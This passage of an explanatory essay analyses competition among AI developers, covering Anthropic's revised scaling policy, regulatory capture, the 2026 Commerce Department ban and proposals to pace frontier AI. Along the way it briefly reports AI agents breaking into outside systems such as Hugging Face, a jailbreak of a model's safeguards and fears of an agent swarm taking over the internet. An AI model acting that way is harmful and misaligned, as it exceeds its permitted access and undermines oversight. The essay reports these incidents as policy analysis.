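| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

The table has no row for a careless competitor close behind, which is the situation people worry about most, and Anthropic doesn't promise to delay in that case. This roughly matches the race models. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the strongest team can be only as careful as its lead allows, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms hold back only as long as their rivals do.

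Anthropic gave up less than the headlines suggested, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI. The old policy already had an escape clause in a footnote. At first Anthropic could relax its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the second version, from October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic therefore had a clause similar to OpenAI's six months before OpenAI did.

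Anthropic also kept all its existing safeguards but changed the starting point for future ones. Its old policy was to begin with strong safeguards and relax them if rivals didn't match them. It now begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic used to promise that once a model could replace an entry-level researcher at the company, it would make a written case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. It replaced that threshold with a much higher one, a model that could fit two years of recent AI progress into one, and no longer promises the written case even then. The change could matter quite soon, because the old threshold no longer looks remote. By June 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code, Axios reported, though writing code is only part of a researcher's job.

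Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. According to Anthropic's February 2026 announcement, eleven other companies had adopted frameworks similar to its own since 2023, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which did so within months of Anthropic. If companies adopt these frameworks because their rivals have, they may also weaken them when their rivals do.

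### What insiders say

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, he wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He thought neither company was acting responsibly, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

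Coxon had little to gain financially. He told Axios, in *Scoop* (2026), that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about the future, saying, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also said that what sometimes seemed like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped people justify pressing on.

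His testimony supports the argument that competition makes developers move too fast, but weakens the argument that it makes them skip safety tests. He had just resigned in protest and had good reason to mention a skipped test, but he didn't report one. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, however, and may not have known of one. His complaint was about the pace itself. A developer can follow every step of its safety procedure and still take a great risk if it builds more powerful models than anyone knows how to control.

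Senior people who stayed in the industry said much the same. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He also said he believed Anthropic was "trying its best". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep going responsibly "at maximum speed for much longer".

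Anthropic replied to Coxon that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. In a television interview, Amodei insisted that Coxon was not mainly talking about Anthropic. Nate Soares (2026) points out in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that Coxon disavowed that claim almost immediately.

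On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, organised by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. The signers declare that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accuse it of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". They include the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI built as fast as possible. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, observes that these people rarely agree on anything about AI.

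The breadth of the coalition shows how widely people distrust Anthropic, but it adds little evidence about what happens inside the company. Most of the signers have never worked there, and the weakened pledge they cite was already public. They single out Anthropic because it markets itself as focused on safety, and they don't claim that it is more reckless than its rivals, which they accuse of being in the same race.

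Amodei had answered similar criticism four weeks earlier. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, he listed nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic business and made AI safer. He wrote, for example, that Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons were so strict that rivals sometimes cited them to sell their own models. If that is true, some customers do choose AI developers for being less strict, as New York's drivers choose garages. Amodei was defending his own record, but one of the nine decisions is easy to check.

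### When developers held back

Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February 2026. On 7 April, it revealed that Claude Mythos had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades in widely used software. It let only a small group of cyber defence partners use the model, and waited until June, when it had stronger safeguards, to make Mythos-class models generally available.

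Amodei thinks the company lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. That is plausible, since developers earn much of a model's income in its first few months. Sceptics can point out that Anthropic released a version of the withheld model just before it filed for its stock-market listing, as The Next Web noted. Holding back a powerful model also brings publicity and saves compute. Still, four months is a long time in this industry, and a firm that cared only about beating its rivals would probably not have waited.

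Anthropic's rivals kept developing their models, and in October Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. The delay therefore gave defenders some extra months to repair their software, but it did not stop others from developing a similar capability. This fits Gan's estimate that one developer's restraint achieves about a quarter of what a common rule would.

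OpenAI paused some of its work in the summer and autumn of 2026 after security incidents in which its models reached systems they were not supposed to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July that one incident had forced the company to pause training. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). From 20 September to 1 October, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

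The August and September pauses together lasted about 25 days. At Gan's rate of about 2.5% of a developer's stake for each month lost to rivals, a developer would lose about 2% of its stake in that time. The actual loss may have been smaller, because the first pause covered only part of OpenAI's training. Just over two weeks after announcing that pause, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which people praised as a "generational leap".

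A short pause after an embarrassing failure is also easier to justify than one before anything has gone wrong. The failure had already damaged OpenAI's reputation, and another soon afterwards could have driven away customers or brought in regulators. The pauses therefore show that a leading developer can stop for a few weeks without losing its place, but not that it would stop for six months because of a danger nobody outside the company had noticed.

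OpenAI's restraint does not appear to have spread quickly. Three weeks after the August announcement, Coxon still described both companies as racing. In the autumn, Anthropic delayed training its next model, but by then it had its own reasons to show that it was serious about a slowdown.

The second pause had a more lasting effect inside OpenAI. The company wrote in November that its most advanced training now ran without live internet access, and that a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. It also began to require one review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before release. OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, thus tightened its rules nine months after Anthropic loosened its own, so it had not joined the general retreat that Williams and Freund feared.

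### Are the leading developers the careless ones?

If carelessness wins the race, one might expect the front-runners to have the worst safety records. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, asks independent experts to grade companies on their safety practices. Its *AI Safety Index* gave these overall grades in 2025:

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 |
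|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C |
| xAI | D | D |
| Meta | D | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D |

The three leading companies got the best grades, and the companies trying to catch up did worse. This pattern fits Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the weak teams take the most risk when each team knows only its own capability. But the difference in grades could also arise because the leaders have more money to spend on safety staff, or because experts can give credit only for what a company discloses, which favors a firm that publishes long policies over one that is careful in private.

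Grades of this kind also rank companies against each other, so they could miss competition making all of them less careful at once. Even in July, no company scored better than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. A company can be the most careful in its industry and still be far from careful enough, which helps to explain how Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, could sign a statement calling Anthropic unsafe after the institute's own experts had given it the top grade. The December grades also came out before Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, so they don't measure whether that change made it less careful.

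### Explanations other than competition

Some risky decisions look like simple mistakes. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it initially obscured from users when the model's safeguards were being applied. Fortune (2026) reported that AI researchers complained and that the company apologised, saying "We made the wrong tradeoff". This episode can be explained without pressure from a rival. OpenAI's security incidents may have been similar mistakes, although people make more mistakes when they hurry.

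Governments also press developers to accept more risk. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon for much of 2026, and The Next Web reported that the Pentagon signed deals with competitors that would accept fewer restrictions. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September that America could not pause because "the Chinese won't pause". This pressure is hard to separate from competition, since a government has more power over a developer when it can buy from a rival instead. Governments can also press developers to take less risk, as the Commerce Department did in June when it made Anthropic withdraw its strongest models for a few weeks.

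Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticises the industry, doubts that Anthropic had much to give up in February. In an article republished by the institute, she says the company is dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself, and that it always paid too little attention to the everyday harm chatbots do. On this view, rivals did not make a careful company careless. That may be too harsh, because the old policy led Anthropic to build stronger filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, which the company kept.

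Anthropic gave several reasons for the change that were unrelated to its rivals. Its tests were much harder to interpret than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing them isn't strong evidence that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models are available before such trials end.

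The old policy may even have encouraged the company to fool itself, because managers have a reason to decide that a model hasn't crossed a threshold if crossing it means an expensive pause. The policy also seemed to require some safeguards that no company could provide. RAND, a research organisation, judged that the strictest level of protection against theft by the most capable states was "currently not possible".

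These are good reasons to rewrite the policy, but they explain less well why Anthropic gave up the pause. Ambiguous tests could equally have led it to pause sooner, once it could no longer show that a model was safe. A developer without rivals could also have waited until better security became possible. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that attributing the change to competitive pressures leaves a lot out "but doesn't seem wrong".

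The new policy gives the strongest reason to agree with him. Suppose Anthropic builds a model that could do the work of a top research team, and can't yet show that catastrophic risk is contained. It promises to delay if no competitor is close, but makes no such promise if a careless competitor is a month behind, even though the model is just as dangerous. Doubts about tests and the limits of security would apply equally in both cases, so the only difference is the rival.

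## Do the serious harms come from firms seeking the state's protection?

Anthropic asks for laws that would bind both it and its rivals, and its critics suspect that it wants protection from competition. Many of these critics trust markets and think that the lasting harm begins with such protection.

### Why a firm might want to be regulated

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires regulation and shapes it for its own benefit. The state can seize money and forbid things, which no company can do, so companies try to use that power for themselves. Stigler listed four things they seek from the state: cash, control over who may enter the market, measures against substitute products (butter producers want officials to suppress margarine) and fixed prices.

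Control over entry is often worth more to a firm than cash, because newcomers would claim a share of any subsidy. Quotas on imported oil cost American consumers at least $5 billion a year in higher prices, although Stigler estimated that $2.5 billion in cash would have pleased the industry just as much. The federal board that controlled airline routes until 1978 had not let in one new major airline since its creation in 1938.

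Firms can also use safety rules against a rival. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry up to 14,000 pounds if it served a single railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

The biggest firms don't always gain the most. Under the oil quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of the oil they used and the largest only 3.8%, because small firms had more influence in politics than in the market. Stigler accepted that some rules, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, simply hurt an industry, though he thought these were exceptions.

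Economists now call this regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese's *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* points out that Stigler's article never uses the phrase. Even admirers think he overclaimed. An essay in ProMarket, the publication of a research centre named after him, lists this as the article's first weakness. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's milder version of the theory, in which a rule can make people safer and still favour large firms. Peltzman's examples are drug trials, which Frazier also criticised, and the 2010 financial reforms, which Congress passed to make banking safer but which led many small banks to close.

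Gordon Tullock, who devised the contest model, drew attention in 1967 to what firms spend on winning such favours, which economists call rent-seeking. He compared it to theft, in which the stolen jewels only change hands but the thief's cutting torch and the owner's safe use up resources that could have made something useful. By Tullock's later formula, three developers competing for a privilege worth $9 billion would together spend $6 billion on lobbying.

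Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how a favour to a few firms can win wide support. After joining a government council in 1976, Yandle was surprised to find that some companies were afraid of losing expensive rules. His example is the law that closes bars on Sundays. Baptists support it because they think drinking is wrong, which gives the law a respectable justification, and bootleggers support it because they sell more illegal alcohol when the bars are shut.

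Yandle's theory explains why a law restricting alcohol sales passes, but one would have to measure how much people drink to know whether the law does any good. Similarly, a developer's profit from a safety rule doesn't show that the danger is imaginary.

### The charge against the leading developers

Mises Wire's *Cronyism and Regulatory Capture*, a June 2026 article from a libertarian institute, applies this reasoning to Anthropic. Announcing Mythos in April while keeping it from the public made the model look dangerous and impressive. The article argues that Anthropic invited the government to favour it over its rivals by presenting itself as the responsible developer of a dangerous technology. OpenAI had used a similar tactic in 2019, when it held back GPT-2, a very weak model by today's standards. The article grants that Amodei and others sincerely fear AI, but says they are asking for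 policies that would make them a lot of money.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, casts safety campaigners as the Baptists and the leading developers as the bootleggers. It thinks strong competition tempts developers to seek the state's protection. The price of AI of a given quality has fallen by about 80% since 2023, and five or six companies have taken turns in the lead. A firm facing that competition would gain a lot from a rule that a smaller rival couldn't afford to follow. Lawmakers also depend on developers to explain the technology, which gives developers a chance to shape the rules.

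This is a plausible account of what developers have to gain, but R Street doesn't name any developer that a safety rule has driven out of the market. Some of the rules Anthropic has supported would do little to keep competitors out. California's disclosure law puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so most newcomers avoid them. Anthropic's request for a lower compute threshold fits the accusation better, because it would bring models that are cheaper to train under the rules, though these would include many of Anthropic's own.

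R Street would rather leave the job to private bodies, such as insurers and product certifiers, which would lose business if their assurances proved worthless. It gives credit-rating agencies as an example. But competition made credit ratings less informative, and insurers have been excluding AI from their policies. Private certifiers also answer to the developers and users who pay them, and a stranger whose computer an AI agent breaks into has no say in the choice of certifier.

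### Would competition be safe without privileges?

The strong version of this view, that competition would prevent serious harm if the state granted no privileges, is wrong about harm to outsiders. OpenAI's agents didn't need a subsidy or a licence to break into Hugging Face, and developers in the models of Armstrong and others race without any government. Nineteenth-century American banks had no deposit insurance or bailouts but still failed more often where new rivals could enter easily.

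A libertarian could reply that the state grants a privilege whenever it fails to protect people's property, for instance by letting a data centre pollute its neighbours' air. But if every failure to stop harm counts as a privilege, the claim that serious harms come from state privilege becomes true by definition. It also supports more state action, because courts would have to make developers pay. Even then, a developer might be unable to pay for a catastrophe. Limited liability, which protects shareholders from a company's debts, is also a legal privilege. Removing it would let victims pursue rich shareholders such as Amazon and Google and make investors more careful, but it wouldn't help if the catastrophe made lawsuits impossible.

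A weaker version of the claim, that privileges make the harm worse, is right about several kinds of privilege, including subsidies. In the earlier example of Tullock's contest, three firms competing for a $90 billion prize spent a total of $60 billion on 2 million chips. If the government paid half the price of each chip, the firms would spend the same amount of their own money and get 4 million chips. The firms and taxpayers would together spend $120 billion on the $90 billion prize. The subsidy removes the limit that normally keeps total spending in such a contest from exceeding the value of the prize.

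An expected rescue works similarly. Suppose a developer wants to borrow $10 billion for a project that has a 40% chance of earning $20 billion and otherwise earns nothing. Lenders refuse, because even if they took everything the project earned, they would get back only $8 billion on average. If the government guarantees the loan, they lend. The developer then gains $4 billion on average, and taxpayers lose $6 billion.

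Liability shields weaken the incentive to take precautions, even for a firm that couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause. The developer in Ramakrishnan's example could lose at most $5 billion, but it would still spend $10 million to cut the probability of catastrophe from 2% to 1%. If a law capped its liability at $500 million, those precautions would save it only $5 million on average, so it wouldn't take them.

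Barriers to entry, by contrast, can make the protected firms more careful, though they also raise prices and keep out new ideas. The banks Keeley studied had more to lose when their charters were valuable, and in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms with fewer rivals spend more on safety. So barriers to entry, which Stigler thought were the privilege firms want most, may be the privilege least likely to intensify a race. This matters for the case against Anthropic, because its critics mostly accuse it of wanting to keep rivals out.

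### What developers have asked for

In May 2023, Sam Altman told a Senate committee that the government might require licences and tests for models above a certain capability level, as The Washington Times (2023) reported. This is close to what Stigler would predict from a market leader. Anthropic endorsed a similar idea when a federal agency asked for comments, according to Mises Wire. But Congress didn't set up a licensing system, so if this was an attempt at regulatory capture, it failed.

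In November 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a federal "backstop" could make it easier to finance chips. She soon withdrew the remark, and Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a bailout and said that other developers would replace any that failed. He was right to say so, because it discourages reckless lending, but lenders may not believe it. More than $3 trillion has been committed to data centres and other projects, so a collapse could hurt enough other businesses to change the government's mind.

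Some developers have also wanted the federal government to override state AI laws, and OpenAI asked for this in March 2025. The House of Representatives then voted to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. A single national rule could help small firms, which can't easily keep track of fifty sets of requirements. But if Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, the largest developers would escape the few duties they have. R Street, which opposes regulatory capture, also objects to the patchwork of state laws, so on this question it wants much the same as OpenAI, one of the companies most likely to attempt capture.

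Controls on chip exports shelter American developers from Chinese ones, and Anthropic supports the controls. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Don't let government pick winners and losers on AI* (2026) presents this as a way to keep rivals from catching up, and quotes Sacks's charge that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". But the industry doesn't have a single interest for the state to serve. The controls cost other American companies a great deal, and both Nvidia, which makes the chips, and Oracle, which rents them out, have objected.

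In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of copying American models on an "industrial scale" by using those models' answers to train their own, The Next Web reported. If the government stopped this, it would protect developers' investment in research, much as a patent does. It would also extend the leading developers' lead, and the race models differ on whether a longer lead makes a race safer.

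### The Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic had refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the US government had put it on a national security blacklist. On 2 June, Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary system for developers to show the government new models before release. A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against its use for hacking. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that someone close to the company told Reuters the government had helped to test the model and approved its release.

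On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. This included foreign nationals in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere would use the models. They believed someone had found a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the technique as little more than asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. The company said the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find them too. It also argued that no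 developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases.

The legal basis was shaky. Lutnick relied partly on a 2018 law about emerging technologies that the department had never used in this way. Customers use Claude over the internet and never receive the model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had advised companies for years that such remote access was not an export. The law firm thinks the reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for concern, but it knows of no precedent for using these rules against all foreigners. One of Anthropic's customers sued, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company.

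On 26 June the government let a group of trusted American organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Anthropic agreed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

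It is still unclear what prompted the letter. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had complained to the White House about the models' safeguards. S&P Global (2026) reported that at a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, would neither confirm nor deny this, but said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call". He said the government had made its own assessment, and that the State, Defense and Energy departments had not needed to approve the letter. If a company could get a competitor's product withdrawn by complaining to officials, that would be a very easy form of rent-seeking. Amazon would be an unlikely company to try this, though, because it owns part of Anthropic and sells its models.

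Alternatively, the government may have been punishing a company it disliked. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* mentions this speculation and points out that nobody had explained why only Anthropic's models were affected. Both motives may have played a part.

### When the firm that wants rules is the one restricted

Anthropic lost its two best models for 18 days, while its main rival kept selling a model that, by Anthropic's account, could find the same flaws. This contradicts a simple theory of capture, in which a firm that lobbies for regulation gets the kind that suits it. Stigler's own theory allows for it. He called the state a potential "resource or threat" to every industry, and wrote that it sometimes singles out an industry for purposes of its own.

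Mises Wire concludes that Anthropic's tactics backfired, because big business that empowers the state "creates a monster beyond their control". This is partly right, since Anthropic's warnings about Mythos helped convince officials that such models were a matter of national security. But the government used a 2018 law, so it didn't need any of the new powers Anthropic had requested. And nothing that happened to Anthropic could have counted against the theory if a favour would have proved capture and a ban proves that capture backfired.

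The episode doesn't show that Anthropic wasn't seeking favours either, since a company can seek them and fail to get them. A better test is whether the rules it supports would burden its rivals more than Anthropic itself. On the day of the ban, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a law could still have blocked Fable 5, but officials would have had to show their evidence. A company hoping for special treatment would have less to gain from that law than from officials who can decide as they please.

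### Licensing without published rules

The letter affected other developers too. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Altman wrote that "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal", although he had proposed licensing three years earlier. The administration approved a general release in July.

Trump's June order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that licensing exists anyway, because developers have seen what may happen to a company that displeases the government. Kessler more or less confirmed this at the hearing by saying companies now knew he had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Some unlikely sources agree with the centre-left think tank. Foundation for American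 Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the voluntary programme an involuntary system of approval. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* describes it as the worst kind of licensing, because the government acted arbitrarily and only after the model was in use.

The administration reportedly finished its framework in August but kept it secret. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says it was still unclear in October which models the framework covered. This secrecy strongly encourages rent-seeking. In Gan's model, losing a month to rivals costs a developer about 2.5% of its stake. For a developer worth $1 trillion, that is $25 billion, so it would pay a lot for quick approval. A published safety standard would require the developer to spend that money on meeting it, but without one, the developer may do better to spend the money on pleasing officials. The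 Center for American Progress worries that a president could hold back one company's model while approving a model from a competitor his family has invested in. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but it would be hard to detect under secret rules.

In May 2026, before the ban, the James Madison Institute, an opponent of regulation, warned that any regulatory choke point would become a political weapon for a later administration. But the government created such a choke point without a new law, so the lack of a formal licensing system was no protection. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that some people in the industry began to miss the previous president's approach to regulation. A company may want formal rules simply because it can plan around them.

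Informal licensing may still have made AI safer, because limited releases give defenders extra time, as the delay of Mythos did. But it controls who can use a finished model and does little to slow the research that produces the next one, and Gan and Coxon see much of the danger in that research.

### Using the race with China to avoid rules

While the critics so far worry that firms exaggerate the danger of AI to get strict rules, the AI Now Institute worries that they exaggerate the danger of losing to China to get weak ones. It says industry advocates have invoked an arms race to oppose a federal privacy law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability. More recently, companies have used the same argument to ask for help. OpenAI, for example, has told the government that letting developers train models on copyrighted work is a matter of national security. It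 has also threatened to move abroad if it doesn't get enough support.

Officials persuaded by such arguments that America must stay ahead will hesitate to slow a leading developer down, and may subsidise it or rescue it if it runs out of money. AI Now fears that these firms are becoming too strategically important to fail. The earlier examples suggest that subsidies and rescues are the privileges most likely to speed up a race. In another article, AI Now says that the companies' growth depends on government contracts and deals for land, even though their executives favour libertarian ideas.

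This account also includes Anthropic, whose CEO, Dario Amodei, has cited the threat of authoritarian governments as a reason to speed up American AI. A company can therefore ask for stricter domestic rules while strengthening the case for racing foreign rivals.

Competition between states can weaken safety rules even if no official does a company a favour, since a government may have its own reasons to fear falling behind. *AI regulation* (Lancieri, 2025) describes how governments use their AI rules to compete with one another and how companies exploit this rivalry. A country with strict rules risks losing developers to a more lenient one, while differences between national rules make business harder for everyone.

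AI Now's evidence that companies make these arguments is stronger than its evidence that the arguments decide what governments do. The June ban shows that national security concerns can also hurt a leading developer.

### Will regulators still be able to act when they know enough?

In *Regulating AI* (2025), Steven Callander, a political economist at Stanford, describes a different kind of race, between regulators and the industry they may need to control. He assumes that regulators learn about much of a technology's harm only by watching people use it. The industry has to grow before they can learn this, and as it grows it gains the power to block new rules, so regulators may no longer be able to act by the time they know what to do.

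An industry's political power depends on how many jobs it provides, how popular it is, how much money it has and how its supporters are spread across electoral districts. A rich industry can become powerful quickly. Callander notes that cryptocurrency companies were the largest political donors in America's 2024 elections.

Slowing the industry's growth may not help on its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that regulators understand a technology's harm only after 500 million people have used it, but the industry can block new rules once it has 300 million users. If the industry grows half as fast, it still gains the power to block rules before regulators understand the harm. To act in time, regulators would have to detect the harm while fewer people are using the technology, for instance by inspecting developers' own tests, or make it harder for the industry to turn its size into political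 power.

Callander offers two ways to limit the AI industry's political power. Congress could give authority over AI to an independent agency before the industry becomes too strong. The industry might capture the agency too, so it matters which agency Congress picks and whether it employs lawyers, economists or engineers. The government could also separate parts of the industry, so that the richest companies are not also the ones with the most employees and the friendliest image. Some companies could then grow large without dominating politics.

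He also expects the first successful firms to use their influence to win technical standards that suit their methods. Newcomers will then copy those methods, since a firm with a different approach might be outlawed just before it overtook the leaders. Nobody would find out if one of the neglected approaches was safer.

The June ban is nearly the opposite of Callander's story. The government had plenty of power and used it within days of a release, but it had not shown that it understood the danger. Anthropic may have been unusually easy to restrict because it had already fallen out with the administration. A developer with better connections might have received a private phone call and a few months to fix the problem.

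Callander hopes that competing developers will also compete in politics, and that each will reveal information about the technology to win officials over. Developers already disagree publicly about regulation. But his work with Hongyi Li suggests that regulators struggle to get the truth about possible harms from firms that hope to profit, and that more competition makes this harder. A regulator could therefore learn more by asking each developer about its rivals than about itself.

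## Can rivals agree to slow down without forming a cartel?

Developers that dislike the race could agree to slow down together. In the race models, such an agreement benefits them and makes the public safer, but in most industries it would probably be illegal.

### Why a safety pact resembles a cartel

Suppose the only two bakers in a town agree to bake fewer loaves so that they can charge more. Each earns more if both keep the agreement, but either could earn even more by secretly baking extra, so they need a way to check each other's output and punish cheating. The two developers in the earlier example face the same problem. If both are careful, each can expect 47.5 instead of 40, but either would do even better by going fast alone.

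The bakers' agreement makes their customers pay more for less bread, while the developers' caution cuts the public's expected loss from 200 to 50. The firms gain in both cases, so we can't tell from their profits which kind of agreement they have made.

A real slowdown could be both kinds at once. The model in the earlier example cost $2 billion to train and earned $600 million a month until a better one appeared four months later, for a profit of $400 million. If all developers agreed to release models every six months instead, it would earn $3.6 billion, for a profit of $1.6 billion. Each developer would release two models a year instead of three, but its yearly profit would rise from $1.2 billion to $3.2 billion. It would make this extra profit even if it did no safety work in the added time, and customers would wait longer for better models.

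### What developers proposed in 2026

In June, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause, Axios reported. The company said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In July, employees of frontier labs published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked for the tools to make a slowdown possible but did not call for one. It had 1,324 signatures by early August, according to Willison (2026). OpenAI offered to help develop such tools under the US government's leadership, in a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

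On 12 September, Amodei called for an actual slowdown. Under his proposal for "pacing", companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm it. He worried that AI had begun to speed up AI research, and that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Researchers can learn a lot about it from today's models, so he believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

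Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each leading developer would give outside evaluators the same access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of development. Third, the governments of those countries would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments. Amodei acknowledged that parts of the second step were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

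Three rivals backed Dario Amodei within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), but they had not agreed on what "slow" meant. Musk wrote that "Dario is right", Altman agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction but said the details needed work.

In November, Amodei (2026) proposed more specific measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The proposed law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If a developer would otherwise produce such a model every four months, the wait could stretch the cycle to six or seven months. The real slowdown would probably be smaller, because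 researchers could keep working with the older model during the wait. Amodei still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

### An accord without a speed limit

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord asks for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the companies also agreed to guard against models accessing systems they aren't supposed to reach, and that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

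The Accord does not limit how fast the companies develop AI. This makes it fairly safe under antitrust law, since the companies did not agree to produce less, but it also leaves the race much as it was. Amodei called it only "a start". David Sacks, the White House adviser, presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An embedded evaluator might also have noticed those warnings, but would have needed some power to make the executives act on them. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf (2026) objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.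 Evaluators who can only report would still help if customers, rivals or officials responded to what they published, but a company could ignore them more easily.

### What antitrust law forbids

The main American law on agreements between competitors is section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most such agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. A few kinds are illegal "per se", meaning courts condemn them without considering any justification, and agreements to limit output are a standard example.

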